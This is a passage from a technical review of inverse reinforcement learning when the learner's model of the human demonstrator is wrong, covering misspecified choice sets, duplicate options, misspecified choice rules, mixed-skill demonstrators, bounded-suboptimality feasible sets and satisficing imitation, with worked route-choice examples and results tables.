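| Yes | Yes | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. In the last row, one case with a regret of 24.7, by far the worst in any class, accounts for about half of the total. That class has only 24 cases, which are too few to estimate its average of 2.059 accurately.

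The first two rows are mirror images because the regret changes sign when the person's actual options and the robot's assumed options are swapped. This holds when the person would choose the same option from either set. If the person has set X and the robot assumes set Y, the regret is the return the robot earns by reasoning with X minus the return it earns by reasoning with Y. Swapping the sets reverses the subtraction. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is therefore zero if every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

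A particular error can still be harmful, and real errors are probably not symmetric. When the robot's choice set is every physically possible movement, it almost always includes options the person never considered and rarely leaves out options they did. The theorem also doesn't apply to the driver who takes D, because this driver would have switched to B on learning about it.

In the worst class, the person's demonstration can be the worst option in the learner's choice set. Suppose the driver knows only D and the 50-minute wander, and chooses D because it is shorter than the wander. If the learner's choice set contains only B and D, it infers the opposite, that the driver chose D because it is longer than B. In one of the grids, a simulated person had two bad demonstrations to choose from and gave the one with slightly less lava. The learner's choice set contained shorter trajectories with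 less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long path and as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests the end of a task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so its choice set also included a trajectory that avoided all the lava and never reached the goal. The person gave a long demonstration that crossed lava, and the robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free one. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for random errors of the same class.

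They suggest giving the robot a large choice set, since this makes the worst class less likely. But a larger set is also more likely to contain a good option that the person has never heard of, which misled the learner about route D. They also suggest that the robot could check with the person when the combination of choice set and demonstration is unlikely. In the driving example, the robot could resolve the uncertainty by asking whether the driver knew about B.

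### Counting the same option twice

A choice set can also mislead the learner when every option in it is real. Suppose the thrifty driver takes B with probability 0.51, and the map is then changed to list B twice, once for each side of a small park on the way. Softmax choice now gives the two versions a combined probability of 0.68, although the driver has no new reason to avoid tolls. Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960.

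The error also changes the inferred weights. In the ten trips described earlier, the driver took B six times, and maximum entropy gave w_t ≈ 0.173 and w_c ≈ 0.69. Listing B twice in the choice set raises its predicted probability, so weaker preferences are enough to explain the same trips. The weights fall to w_t ≈ 0.115 and w_c ≈ 0.40, and the estimated value of a unit of toll falls from 4.0 minutes to about 3.5.

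Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, pointed out that this problem is unavoidable for robots. The movements of a robot arm form a continuum, so every movement has countless near-copies. A path through open space has many more of them than a path that squeezes between two obstacles.

Bobu and colleagues base their solution on an economic model by Gul and colleagues in which people first choose an attribute and then choose among the options that have it. The solution treats a trajectory's feature totals as its attribute. The person chooses a set of feature totals by the softmax rule, then picks at random among the trajectories that have them. Two exact copies therefore share the probability of one option, and the combined probability of B stays at 0.51.

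For near-copies, they replace exact matching with a similarity s(τ, τ′), which is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls smoothly as the features move apart. The probability of a trajectory becomes

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′), with the sum running over all trajectories τ′.

The denominator measures how crowded the choice set is around τ. They call the model LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

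To test LESS, researchers asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle in a grid. One group chose between two equally short paths, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that were just as short. Softmax choice, calibrated on the first group, predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left. LESS treated the three paths on the right as a single option and predicted 47.5 per cent.

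The result was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the true share could also lie between the two predictions. People favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the demonstrator followed that model's own choice rule. The differences came from how crowded the choice set was around each demonstration. When a demonstration has many close neighbours, softmax choice spreads probability thinly among them, so a learner that assumes it infers too little from the demonstration. When a demonstration is unusual, the learner infers too much. In one simulated set of demonstrations, most paths kept away from both of two objects, but two paths passed close to one of them. Those two paths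 were in a more crowded region, so the softmax learner gave them little weight. It happened to reach the right answer, but it would have been confidently wrong if the two paths had been in the less crowded region.

The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm through three tasks with a coffee mug. The learner had to estimate the partition function from a sample of trajectories, so the researchers repeated the inference with ten samples of each size. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than softmax choice across samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not across larger ones. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, softmax choice was more consistent. The researchers didn't know the participants' true reward functions, so they measured how consistent the answers were, not how accurate.

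LESS also requires specifying which features make options seem alike. In the online study, the difference between left and right did not affect the reward but did affect similarity. LESS still outperformed softmax choice in a simulation where the demonstrators followed LESS and the learner's model omitted two such features. Bobu and colleagues caution that this result could reverse if a missing feature makes every option look different to the person.

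### Which wrong choice rules are harmless?

Even when the learner considers the correct options, it may assume the wrong rule for how people choose among them. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased demonstrators as softmax choosers harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to describe every way a demonstrator's choice rule could differ from the one the learner assumes without harming inference.

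They consider an ideal learner with unlimited data. The demonstrator has a true reward function R and behaves according to some rule g, so the learner observes the policy g(R). The learner assumes a different rule f and settles on a reward function R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R).

The assumed rule f is robust to g if R̂ is equivalent to R for every possible R. The definition also requires that assuming f yields a reward function equivalent to R when f is the correct rule, and that g never produces a policy that f could not produce for any reward function.

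Calling two reward functions "equivalent" can mean either that they have the same optimal policies or that they rank all policies in the same order. Having the same optimal policies is enough for a robot that will find an optimal policy, but not for one that has to choose between suboptimal policies.

| Assumed rule | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
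|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Softmax over actions | The true rule can be anything that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

Under the optimality model, the learner assumes that whatever the demonstrator does is optimal, so if the demonstrator acts suboptimally, the inferred reward function has the wrong optimal policies. Even an optimal demonstrator does not reveal the whole ranking.

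Softmax choice tolerates much more. Suppose a driver takes the best route on 70 per cent of mornings and each of the other three on 10 per cent, however good or bad they are. A softmax learner that can give each route its own reward correctly infers that the most common route is the best, but it also infers that the other three are equally good, because the driver takes them equally often. If the best route were closed, the learner would have no basis for choosing among the others.

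A wrong β leaves even the full ranking unchanged, because it only changes the scale of the inferred weights. With only a few trips, though, it can still make the learner overconfident or underconfident. In the causal entropy model, the weight on entropy plays a similar role to 1/β.

None of the three rules tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about where actions lead. This is surprising in the case of the discount factor, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a person can pay a deposit that costs them 1,000 units of reward now and get back something worth 1,112.2 at the next step. If they discount by 0.9 per step, the deal is worth

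−1,000 + 0.9 × 1,112.2 ≈ 1,

so a softmax chooser usually accepts. A learner that knows the cost of the deposit but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 needs the repayment to be worth only 1,100 to explain the same behaviour. At the person's real discount factor, a repayment of 1,100 would make the deal worth −10, and the learner's reward function would recommend refusing it.

If the learner keeps using 0.91 in the same task, the two errors cancel and it still accepts the deal. The mistake matters when someone combines the inferred reward with a different discount factor, for example to correct the demonstrator's impatience, which they regard as a bias. Wrong beliefs about probabilities cause a similar problem. A gamble that wins or loses 1,000 is worth nothing at even odds but 20 if the chance of winning is 0.51.

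Skalse and Abate also showed that none of these rules guarantees a reward function with the right optimal policies once the discount factor or the effects of actions change, even if the learner's assumptions were correct. This undermines one of the main reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour, which is to apply it in situations the demonstrator never faced. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer work that brings these results together, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that this matters less for imitation, where a learned reward can be useful without matching what the demonstrator wants.

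### Almost the right rule

These theorems only distinguish equivalent reward functions from different ones, so they do not show whether a nearly correct rule leads to a nearly correct reward function. To study this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions. They removed everything that cannot affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as the bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, then scaled both functions to the same length and took half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A value of 0.5 means that the scaled functions, viewed as arrows, are 60 degrees apart.

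By this measure, neither softmax choice nor maximum causal entropy guarantees an error below 1 when the observed policy differs even slightly from the one the rule predicts. For example, an almost indifferent driver with w_t = 0.001 and w_c = 0.005 takes B with probability 0.252. If both weights change sign, that probability falls to 0.248. A shift of less than half a percentage point can therefore reverse the signs of both weights the learner infers.

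The driver loses very little from this mistake, since their best and worst routes differ by 0.015 units of return, compared with 1.5 for the thrifty driver. The distance does not reflect how much the person cares, because it scales all reward functions to the same length. It is a good measure of whether the learner has correctly inferred what someone wants, but a poor measure of how much they would lose if the inference were wrong.

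If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the environment, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This applies to optimality, softmax choice and maximum causal entropy, and probably to almost any other sensible rule that discounts the future exponentially.

These are worst-case results. Some possible reward function leads to a large error, but perhaps no real person has that reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions the learner considers could avoid some of the problems, provided the true one remains among them. In the deposit example, the error comes from two large rewards that almost cancel, so a learner that could rule out such combinations would be less sensitive to small errors in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate also recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, as Ibarz and colleagues did with comparisons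 in Atari.

### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins with a negative result but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It measures error in the learner's model of the person by relative entropy, which is small when the model gives a reasonable probability to everything the person tends to do. Error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

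Their negative theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed choice rule, the true rule could be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still make the reward error more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a hypothetical person who wants something quite different from what the learner infers, but has a slight extra tendency towards exactly the actions in the data.

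For example, suppose the learner assumes that a person is equally likely to choose any steering angle between 0 and 1. The person does choose this way 99.9 per cent of the time, but otherwise picks an angle within a range one millionth wide. The relative entropy is only about 0.006, yet angles in that range are about a thousand times more probable than the learner assumes. If all the data fall there, the learner and someone who knows the true rule will reach very different conclusions. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the peculiar behaviour must coincide exactly with the data. Such a dataset would also be unusual, since the person chooses an angle outside that range nearly all the time.

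Their positive theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. For both the assumed rule and the true one, the logarithm of an action's probability must curve downwards as the reward weights change, by at least some amount c everywhere. If an action becomes less likely as a weight increases, it can't become more likely again as the weight increases further. Under this condition,

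average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy,

where the first average is over possible datasets and the second is over the states that the person visits. Halving the error in the model then halves the largest possible error in the reward.

The strength of this guarantee depends on c, and it is weakest for the most consistent demonstrators. For softmax choice among the four routes, the curvature with respect to w_t is the variance of the driver's travel time. That variance is about 40 for the thrifty driver at β = 1, but only 0.009 at β = 10, when the driver almost always takes B. A guarantee that covers both drivers has to use the smaller number. An average relative entropy of 0.01 then allows a squared error of more than 2, although the thrifty driver's weights are only 0.1 and 0.5.

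Hong and colleagues also showed that the relative entropy is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the person's beliefs about where actions lead. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that tiny errors in either can have large effects, because strong log-concavity excludes their difficult cases. The bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell described leave behaviour unchanged, so the probability of every action stays the same however large the bonus. Strong log-concavity rules out any change to the weights that leaves all these probabilities the same, and Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of weights fits the data best.

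The two groups also disagree about how to measure the error. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can have very similar weights and still rank policies in opposite orders, as with the nearly indifferent driver. They add that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which strong log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on the guarantee in such a case could lead to very bad inferences that go unnoticed.

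Their experiments suggest that moderate errors in the model of the demonstrator may be tolerable when the learner already knows most of the reward function. In three small grids, the only unknown was the value of reaching a goal. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position. The demonstrators either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred number.

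Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play inferred the wrong position for the landing pad. The researchers then gradually mixed the imitation policy into the learner's model of the players. The learner's estimate improved as the model came closer to the players' behaviour, and small remaining errors in the model did not cause large errors in the estimate. The learner had to infer only the pad's position, a single number, so it could not mistake a bias for a preference about anything else.

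## 2020–2026: demonstrators of different skill

Many sets of demonstrations come from several people. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to data from 25 taxi drivers, and Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate ten Lunar Lander players. Pooling demonstrations in this way makes common behaviour look good, even when most of the demonstrators are doing the task badly.

Suppose four drivers share the thrifty driver's preferences, and only routes B and D are open. An experienced driver takes B ten times. Three newcomers follow the road signs along D, ten times each. D is three times as common as B in the pooled record, so a softmax learner sets −10w_t = log 3. This gives w_t ≈ −0.11, a negative weight, which implies that the drivers like spending time on the road.

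### A separate β for each person

One remedy is to give each demonstrator their own rationality parameter, β, and estimate it together with the reward. Trips by a single driver determine only the product of β and the reward weights. Adding a second driver with the same weights also determines the ratio of the two drivers' β values. If one driver's odds of choosing B over A are 2.7 to 1 and the other's are 7.4 to 1, the log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the second driver's β is twice the first's. But β values of 1 and 2 fit the trips as well as values of 2 and 4 with all the weights halved, so the learner still has to fix the scale of the weights.

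When a learner requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, a wrong β distorts the preferences it infers. Under this constraint, the thrifty driver has w_t = 1/6, w_c = 5/6 and β = 0.6, so a unit of toll is worth five minutes. Given a long record of this driver's trips, a learner that sets β at 6 infers that a unit of toll is worth only 2.8 minutes, because such a consistent driver would divide their trips between A and B only if the two were nearly equal. A learner that sets β at 0.06 infers that time doesn't matter at all, because it needs all the available weight on tolls to explain why such a careless driver avoids them so often.

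Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, measured the effect of assuming the wrong skill level. Their simulated people steered a mobile robot across grids containing roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The learner started with a list of possible combinations of reward weights and skill, and updated the probability of each by Bayes' rule after every trip. In 300 runs of 20 trips each, a learner that instead assumed a skill level from the wrong group, such as low skill for an expert, had about 100 times as much regret, measured as the error in the values of states.

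This test was harsh on the fixed assumption, and it favored joint estimation because the true combination was always on the joint learner's list. When Carreno-Medrano and colleagues left it off, the joint learner's regret was about six times larger.

They also used recordings of real people, who had drawn roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot through it by remote control. Six people each provided one usable trajectory. The learner inferred how much each person cared about a short path, restricted areas and their own roads. The researchers then planned a new path for each person using the inferred weights and almost no noise. They measured skill by a temperature, which corresponds to 1/β, so lower values mean greater skill.

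| User | Inferred temperature | Steps, person | Steps, new plan | Wrong-way steps, person | Wrong-way steps, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 148 | 122 | 3 | 5 |
| 02 | 0.30 | 130 | 120 | 15 | 3 |
| 06 | 0.30 | 162 | 112 | 23 | 37 |
| 07 | 0.87 | 132 | 118 | 15 | 1 |
| 05 | 0.99 | 168 | 132 | 36 | 3 |
| 08 | 1.00 | 176 | 110 | 40 | 0 |

User 08 went the wrong way along a road 40 times, but the learner still inferred that this person cared about roads, and the new plan follows them perfectly. User 01 spent 86 of 148 steps on the roads, but the learner inferred that roads didn't matter to this person. The new plan avoids the roads altogether, although user 01 had drawn them. Nobody knows these people's true weights, so the study cannot show whether either inference is right.

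User 07 drove almost as well as user 02 but received a much lower skill rating. From a single trajectory, the learner could not distinguish a skilled driver who did not care about roads from an unskilled one who did not care about restricted areas.

### Skill that depends on the situation

A person may be good at one part of a task and bad at another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give the example of one demonstrator who is good at washing dishes and another who is good at vacuuming. Their method, ILEED, knows who provided each demonstration but not how skilled anyone is. It describes each state by the skills it requires, f(s), and each person i by the skills they have, ω_i. The person's expertise in that state is

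ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If π\* is the best policy and there are |A| actions, the person acts according to

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|.

An expert follows π\*, and a demonstrator with no expertise acts at random. ILEED jointly fits the policy, the required skills and the personal skills to maximise the probability of the recorded actions. If every ρ equals 1, ILEED becomes behavioural cloning.

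Different combinations of expertise and best policy can explain the same demonstrations, much as different combinations of β and reward scale can. A driver who takes B on 70 per cent of mornings and each other route on 10 per cent could be an expert whose best policy is that mixture, or could have an expertise of 0.6 when the best policy is always to take B. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears if the learner knows which skills each state requires and the states share enough of them. The learner then can't lower everyone's expertise in one state without changing it in others, where the new values wouldn't fit the data.

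On grid worlds, robot control and chess endgames, ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average and 60 per cent at most. It learns a policy, not a reward function, but Beliaev and Pedarsani published a version for inverse reinforcement learning in 2025.

Neither softmax choice with a separate β nor ILEED would identify the experienced driver in the opening example as the expert. If that driver is the expert and the newcomers choose at random between B and D, the probability of the newcomers' 30 trips is (1/2)³⁰. If the newcomers are experts who enjoy driving and the experienced driver chooses at random, the probability of the experienced driver's ten trips is (1/2)¹⁰. The second explanation makes the observed trips about a million times more probable. Both models measure skill by consistency, so they can discount people who make scattered errors but not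 a majority who all make the same error.

### Declaring how bad each demonstrator might be

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes the demonstrators' skill as an input instead of estimating it. Someone specifies an upper bound ε_k on the suboptimality gap of each demonstrator k, and the learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

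To write this as a formula, let d_k be the demonstrator's occupancy, the discounted share of time that they spend on each combination of state and action. With a reward r for each combination, r · d_k is the demonstrator's average discounted reward. The feasible reward set is

F = {r : max r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every k},

where the maximum is over the occupancies d of all possible policies. The rewards must be nonnegative and add up to 1, because a bound on the gap means nothing until the scale is fixed.

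The maximum looks awkward, but a linear programme can handle it. A reward function belongs to F exactly when there is a value v(s) for each state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action, and

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator,

where μ is the distribution over starting states. The first condition makes v at least as high as the value of the best policy, and the second keeps each demonstrator close enough to it. With one demonstrator and a bound of zero, these are the original optimality constraints of 2000 in another form.

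Two poor drivers can be enough to identify a reward in this way. Suppose the learner knows that w_c = 0.5 and wants to find w_t. One driver always takes D and another always takes A. With the thrifty driver's weights, each has a return of −4, 1 less than the return of B, so the learner receives a bound of 1 for both.

- The driver on D falls short of B by 10w_t. This can be at most 1, so w_t ≤ 0.1.
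- The driver on A falls short of B by 2 − 10w_t. This can also be at most 1, so w_t ≥ 0.1.

The two constraints leave exactly w_t = 0.1, and B is the best route, although neither driver ever took it.

The result doesn't change if nine drivers take D and only one takes A, because repeating a constraint adds no information. But maximum entropy, with β = 1 and the same known toll weight, gives w_t ≈ 0.086 when the two routes are equally common and about −0.15 when nine drivers in ten take D.

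### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator can only remove reward functions from the set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator with occupancy d′ and bound ε′ removes at least one exactly when

ε′ < max (suboptimality gap of d′ under r), with the maximum over every r still in F.

With only the driver on D, every w_t below 0.1 fits, including negative values. The driver on A would perform very badly under some of these values, so that driver's bound rules them out. A third driver who always takes C falls 1.5 short under the one remaining reward. If the declared bound is 1.5, this driver gives no further information about the reward.

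A simpler condition is enough to guarantee progress. Let Z be the set of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators have visited, and α the share of time that the new one spends outside it. The set shrinks if

ε′ < α / |Z|.

The proof uses a reward function that gives every visited pair 1/|Z| and every other pair zero. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the new one loses α/|Z|. The condition ε′ < α/|Z| is hard to meet in large tasks. If the earlier demonstrators visited 200 pairs and the new one spends a quarter of the time elsewhere, ε′ has to be below 0.00125. The exact condition can hold even when this one fails.

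### Recovering the right rewards

A smaller set is useful only if the rewards left in it lead to good behaviour. Kim and colleagues measure this by the suboptimality gap of the truly optimal policy, with occupancy d\*, under the worst reward function still in the set. They prove two limits on this gap, both of which assume that the declared bounds hold for the target reward functions.

One limit applies when the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, behave almost optimally:

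gap ≤ min (‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε),

where d is a weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies, ε is the same average of their bounds, and ‖d − d\*‖₁ adds up the differences in time spent on each pair. If one demonstrator spends 2 per cent of the time in the wrong places and has a bound of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05.

The other limit needs no one who is close to optimal. Take any reward function r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k who can rule it out, together with a reward function r′ for which d\* really is optimal, such that

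(r̃ − r′) · (d\* − d_k) > 0, and the gap of d_k under r′ is between ε_k − δ and ε_k.

In other words, the demonstrator has nearly used up their bound under r′, and moving from r′ to r̃ makes them look worse compared with the optimal policy. The demonstrator's gap under r̃ is the sum of three terms:

gap of d\* under r̃ + (r̃ − r′) · (d\* − d_k) + gap of d_k under r′.

The first term is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least ε_k − δ, so their sum exceeds ε_k and r̃ is not in the set. If every such r̃ has a demonstrator like this, the gap is at most δ.

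For example, w_t = 0.25 would wrongly make A the best route, ahead of B by 0.5. It would also widen B's lead over D from 1 to 2.5. The driver on D would then have a gap of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, which exceeds the bound of 1.

Kim and colleagues also show that a finite number of demonstrators can satisfy a slightly stricter version of the requirement. The theorem explains how varied demonstrators can help, but a learner can't use it to determine when it has enough of them, because checking the requirement involves knowing the optimal policy.

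### Where likelihoods go wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods still have a large error even though the first limit is close to zero. In the maximum entropy case, a₁ is the better of two actions. One demonstrator almost always takes a₁. Many others always take a₂, and their declared bound of 1 allows for the worst possible behaviour. The estimator converts each bound into a fixed β above zero and fits one reward to all the demonstrators.

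If β is 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for the bad ones, then by their formula 22 bad demonstrators are enough to make the estimate favour a₂ by at least 0.5. The feasible set does not depend on the number of bad demonstrators. If the good demonstrator takes a₂ 1 per cent of the time and has a bound of 0.01, no reward left in the set can favour a₂ by more than about 0.01.

The proof covers only values of β fixed in advance, so it does not apply to Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' joint estimation, although the three newcomers on route D cause a similar problem for that method. The proof would also not apply to an estimator that gave the bad demonstrators a β of zero, because they would then have no influence on the reward.

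The ranking case uses the likelihood of T-REX and D-REX with three actions, of which a₁ is the best:

| Demonstrator | Behaviour | Declared bound |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Always a₁ | 0 |
| Two mixed | a₁ with probability ρ, otherwise a₂ | 1 − ρ |
| Bad | Always a₃ | 1 |

The learner receives three comparisons. Each mixed demonstrator is better than the bad one, and so is the good one. All three are correct. With rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ that are nonnegative and add up to 1, it maximises

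2 log σ(ρr₁ + (1 − ρ)r₂ − r₃) + log σ(r₁ − r₃),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Any reward given to a₃ would be better spent on a₂, so r₃ = 0 and the rewards are (t, 1 − t, 0) for some t. For ρ = 0.05, the slope of the objective is

−1.8 σ(−0.95 + 0.9t) + σ(−t).

This is negative for every t from 0 to 1, because the first term is at least 0.502 in size and the second is at most 0.5. The best fit is therefore t = 0, which gives the whole reward to a₂. Two comparisons favour a₂ and only one favours a₁, so the likelihood is higher when a₂ gets the reward. Under this reward, the optimal action a₁ has a suboptimality gap of 1, the largest possible. The feasible set contains no such reward, because the good demonstrator's bound of zero means that a₁ must be the best action.

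The result in this example depends on the ranking being incomplete. The learner receives no comparisons that rank the good demonstrator above the mixed ones, which a complete ranking would include. Including those two comparisons adds 2 log σ(0.95(2t − 1)) to the objective. The slope is then positive for every t, and the estimate gives the whole reward to a₁. T-REX normally trains on pairs from the whole ranked list, which would have been enough in this example.

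### Portals and calculators

Even a correct feasible set contains degenerate reward functions, such as constant ones. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function from the set that maximises the demonstrators' average margin over a baseline policy known to be much worse.

They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each move an agent from one square to another. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on until the last knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the gap of the optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps. A smaller gap is better.

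| Demonstrators | Feasible set, one demonstrator | Feasible set, all 20 | Maximum entropy, one demonstrator | Maximum entropy, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The bottom row is more striking because none of its demonstrators was close to optimal. However, the experiment doesn't test different bounds, since every demonstrator had a bound of 0.1 and a β of 1, including the one who knew all 20 portals. The researchers left out the ranking method because it did worse than the other two and needs an ordering that they did not assume.

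The language-model experiment used arithmetic questions that take between one and five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers, and measured how often it scored a fully correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than the 0.5 that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

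The choice of baseline probably explains some of this difference. Every tool name in the baseline answers was "unknown", the same mistake the demonstrators made. Comparing the demonstrations with this baseline therefore picks out the correct calls, and the maximum entropy learner had no such comparison. Giving both methods the same baseline would show how much the bounds contribute.

### Where the bounds would come from

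A suboptimality gap depends on the true reward function, which the learner is trying to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown and suggest tuning them. The analyst starts with loose bounds and tightens them while tracking performance on separate validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. But measuring performance requires an independent standard of success, and an analyst who has a good one may have less need for inverse reinforcement learning.

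Loose bounds are fairly safe in the example with drivers on A and D. If both bounds are 2 instead of 1, the learner can infer only that w_t is between 0 and 0.2, but B is the best route throughout that range. If both are 3, the range widens to −0.05 to 0.25, and some of the remaining rewards favour A or D.

Bounds that are too tight are more dangerous. If both bounds are 0.9, no reward satisfies them, so the mistake is at least detectable. If the analyst instead declares the driver on A optimal and gives the driver on D a bound of 3, the learner keeps values of w_t from 0.2 to 0.25. These values satisfy every constraint, but they all make A at least as good as B and exclude the true value of 0.1. The version for neural networks penalises violations instead of forbidding them, so even contradictory bounds produce a reward function, and the analyst has to notice the penalty to detect the problem.

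### Acceptable instead of best

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, need neither a bound nor a skill level. They return to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, but keep the threshold that Jeon and colleagues replaced with softmax choice. A trajectory is acceptable if its cost, under the demonstrator's own weights, is below a level that the learner never sees. For example, a novice may accept any lunar landing that doesn't crash, however slow or jerky. The level can differ from one demonstration to the next as the person improves or gets tired.

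The learner can still be sure of acceptance in one situation. If its trajectory has no more of any cost feature than the demonstration, then it costs no more whatever nonnegative weights the person has. Like Syed and Schapire's game, this requires knowing the sign of each feature. The method, called MinSubFI, measures how far a trajectory τ is from beating a demonstration τ_D on every feature by a margin:

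subdominance = Σ max(0, α_j [f_j(τ) − f_j(τ_D)] + 1), with the sum running over features j.

A feature adds nothing to the subdominance once the learner is better than the demonstration on that feature by at least 1/α_j. Training adjusts both the policy and the slopes α_j to reduce the average subdominance over all demonstrations. A demonstration that the learner beats by these margins on every feature has no further influence on training, so bad demonstrations lose their influence without any estimate of skill.

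Suppose the demonstrations are one trip by A and one by D, with slopes of 0.1 for minutes and 0.25 for tolls. No route is both as fast as A and as cheap as D, so no route is certain to satisfy both drivers. The average subdominance is 2 for A, 1.5 for B, 2.25 for C and 2.5 for D, so the learner prefers B. With a slope of 0.05 for tolls, it would prefer A. The slopes therefore partly determine the trade-off between time and tolls, as reward weights do in other methods, although this method does not present them as anyone's preferences.

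Shah and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new demonstrations. If S of the N training demonstrations still affect the objective for at least one feature when training ends, then on average the policy is acceptable for at least a share 1 − S/N of new demonstrations. If 20 of 100 demonstrations still affect the objective, the guaranteed share is 80 per cent. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from one population and that the possible feature totals form a convex set.

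MinSubFI was tested on five simulated control tasks, each with 100 demonstrations of mixed quality from a partly trained agent, and on Lunar Lander with recordings of human non-experts. The table gives average true returns for the main version of the method.

| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | Adversarial imitation | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 199 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | −171 | 256 | 268 |
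| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 601 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 20 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −569 | −254 | 193 |

MinSubFI beat the average demonstration in every row. A version of T-REX that used the same hand-chosen features did better in Hopper, scoring 2,657, but failed in Walker. With human players, only the main version of MinSubFI scored above the demonstrations, while the other four versions scored between −487 and 6.

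The researchers also measured how often each policy was certain to be acceptable, relative to a randomly chosen demonstration. The main version of MinSubFI had a higher rate than the random demonstration in all five simulated tasks, by factors of 1.03 to 2.64. But a high rate did not always mean a high return. In Lunar Lander, the version that learned its own features had the highest relative rate, 2.24, but an average return of −269. In Hopper, adversarial imitation had the highest relative rate, 6.40, but a lower return than the average demonstration. This may be partly because costs add up over time, so an attempt that ends early accumulates less.

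## 2024–2026: human-written answers preferred to a language model's own

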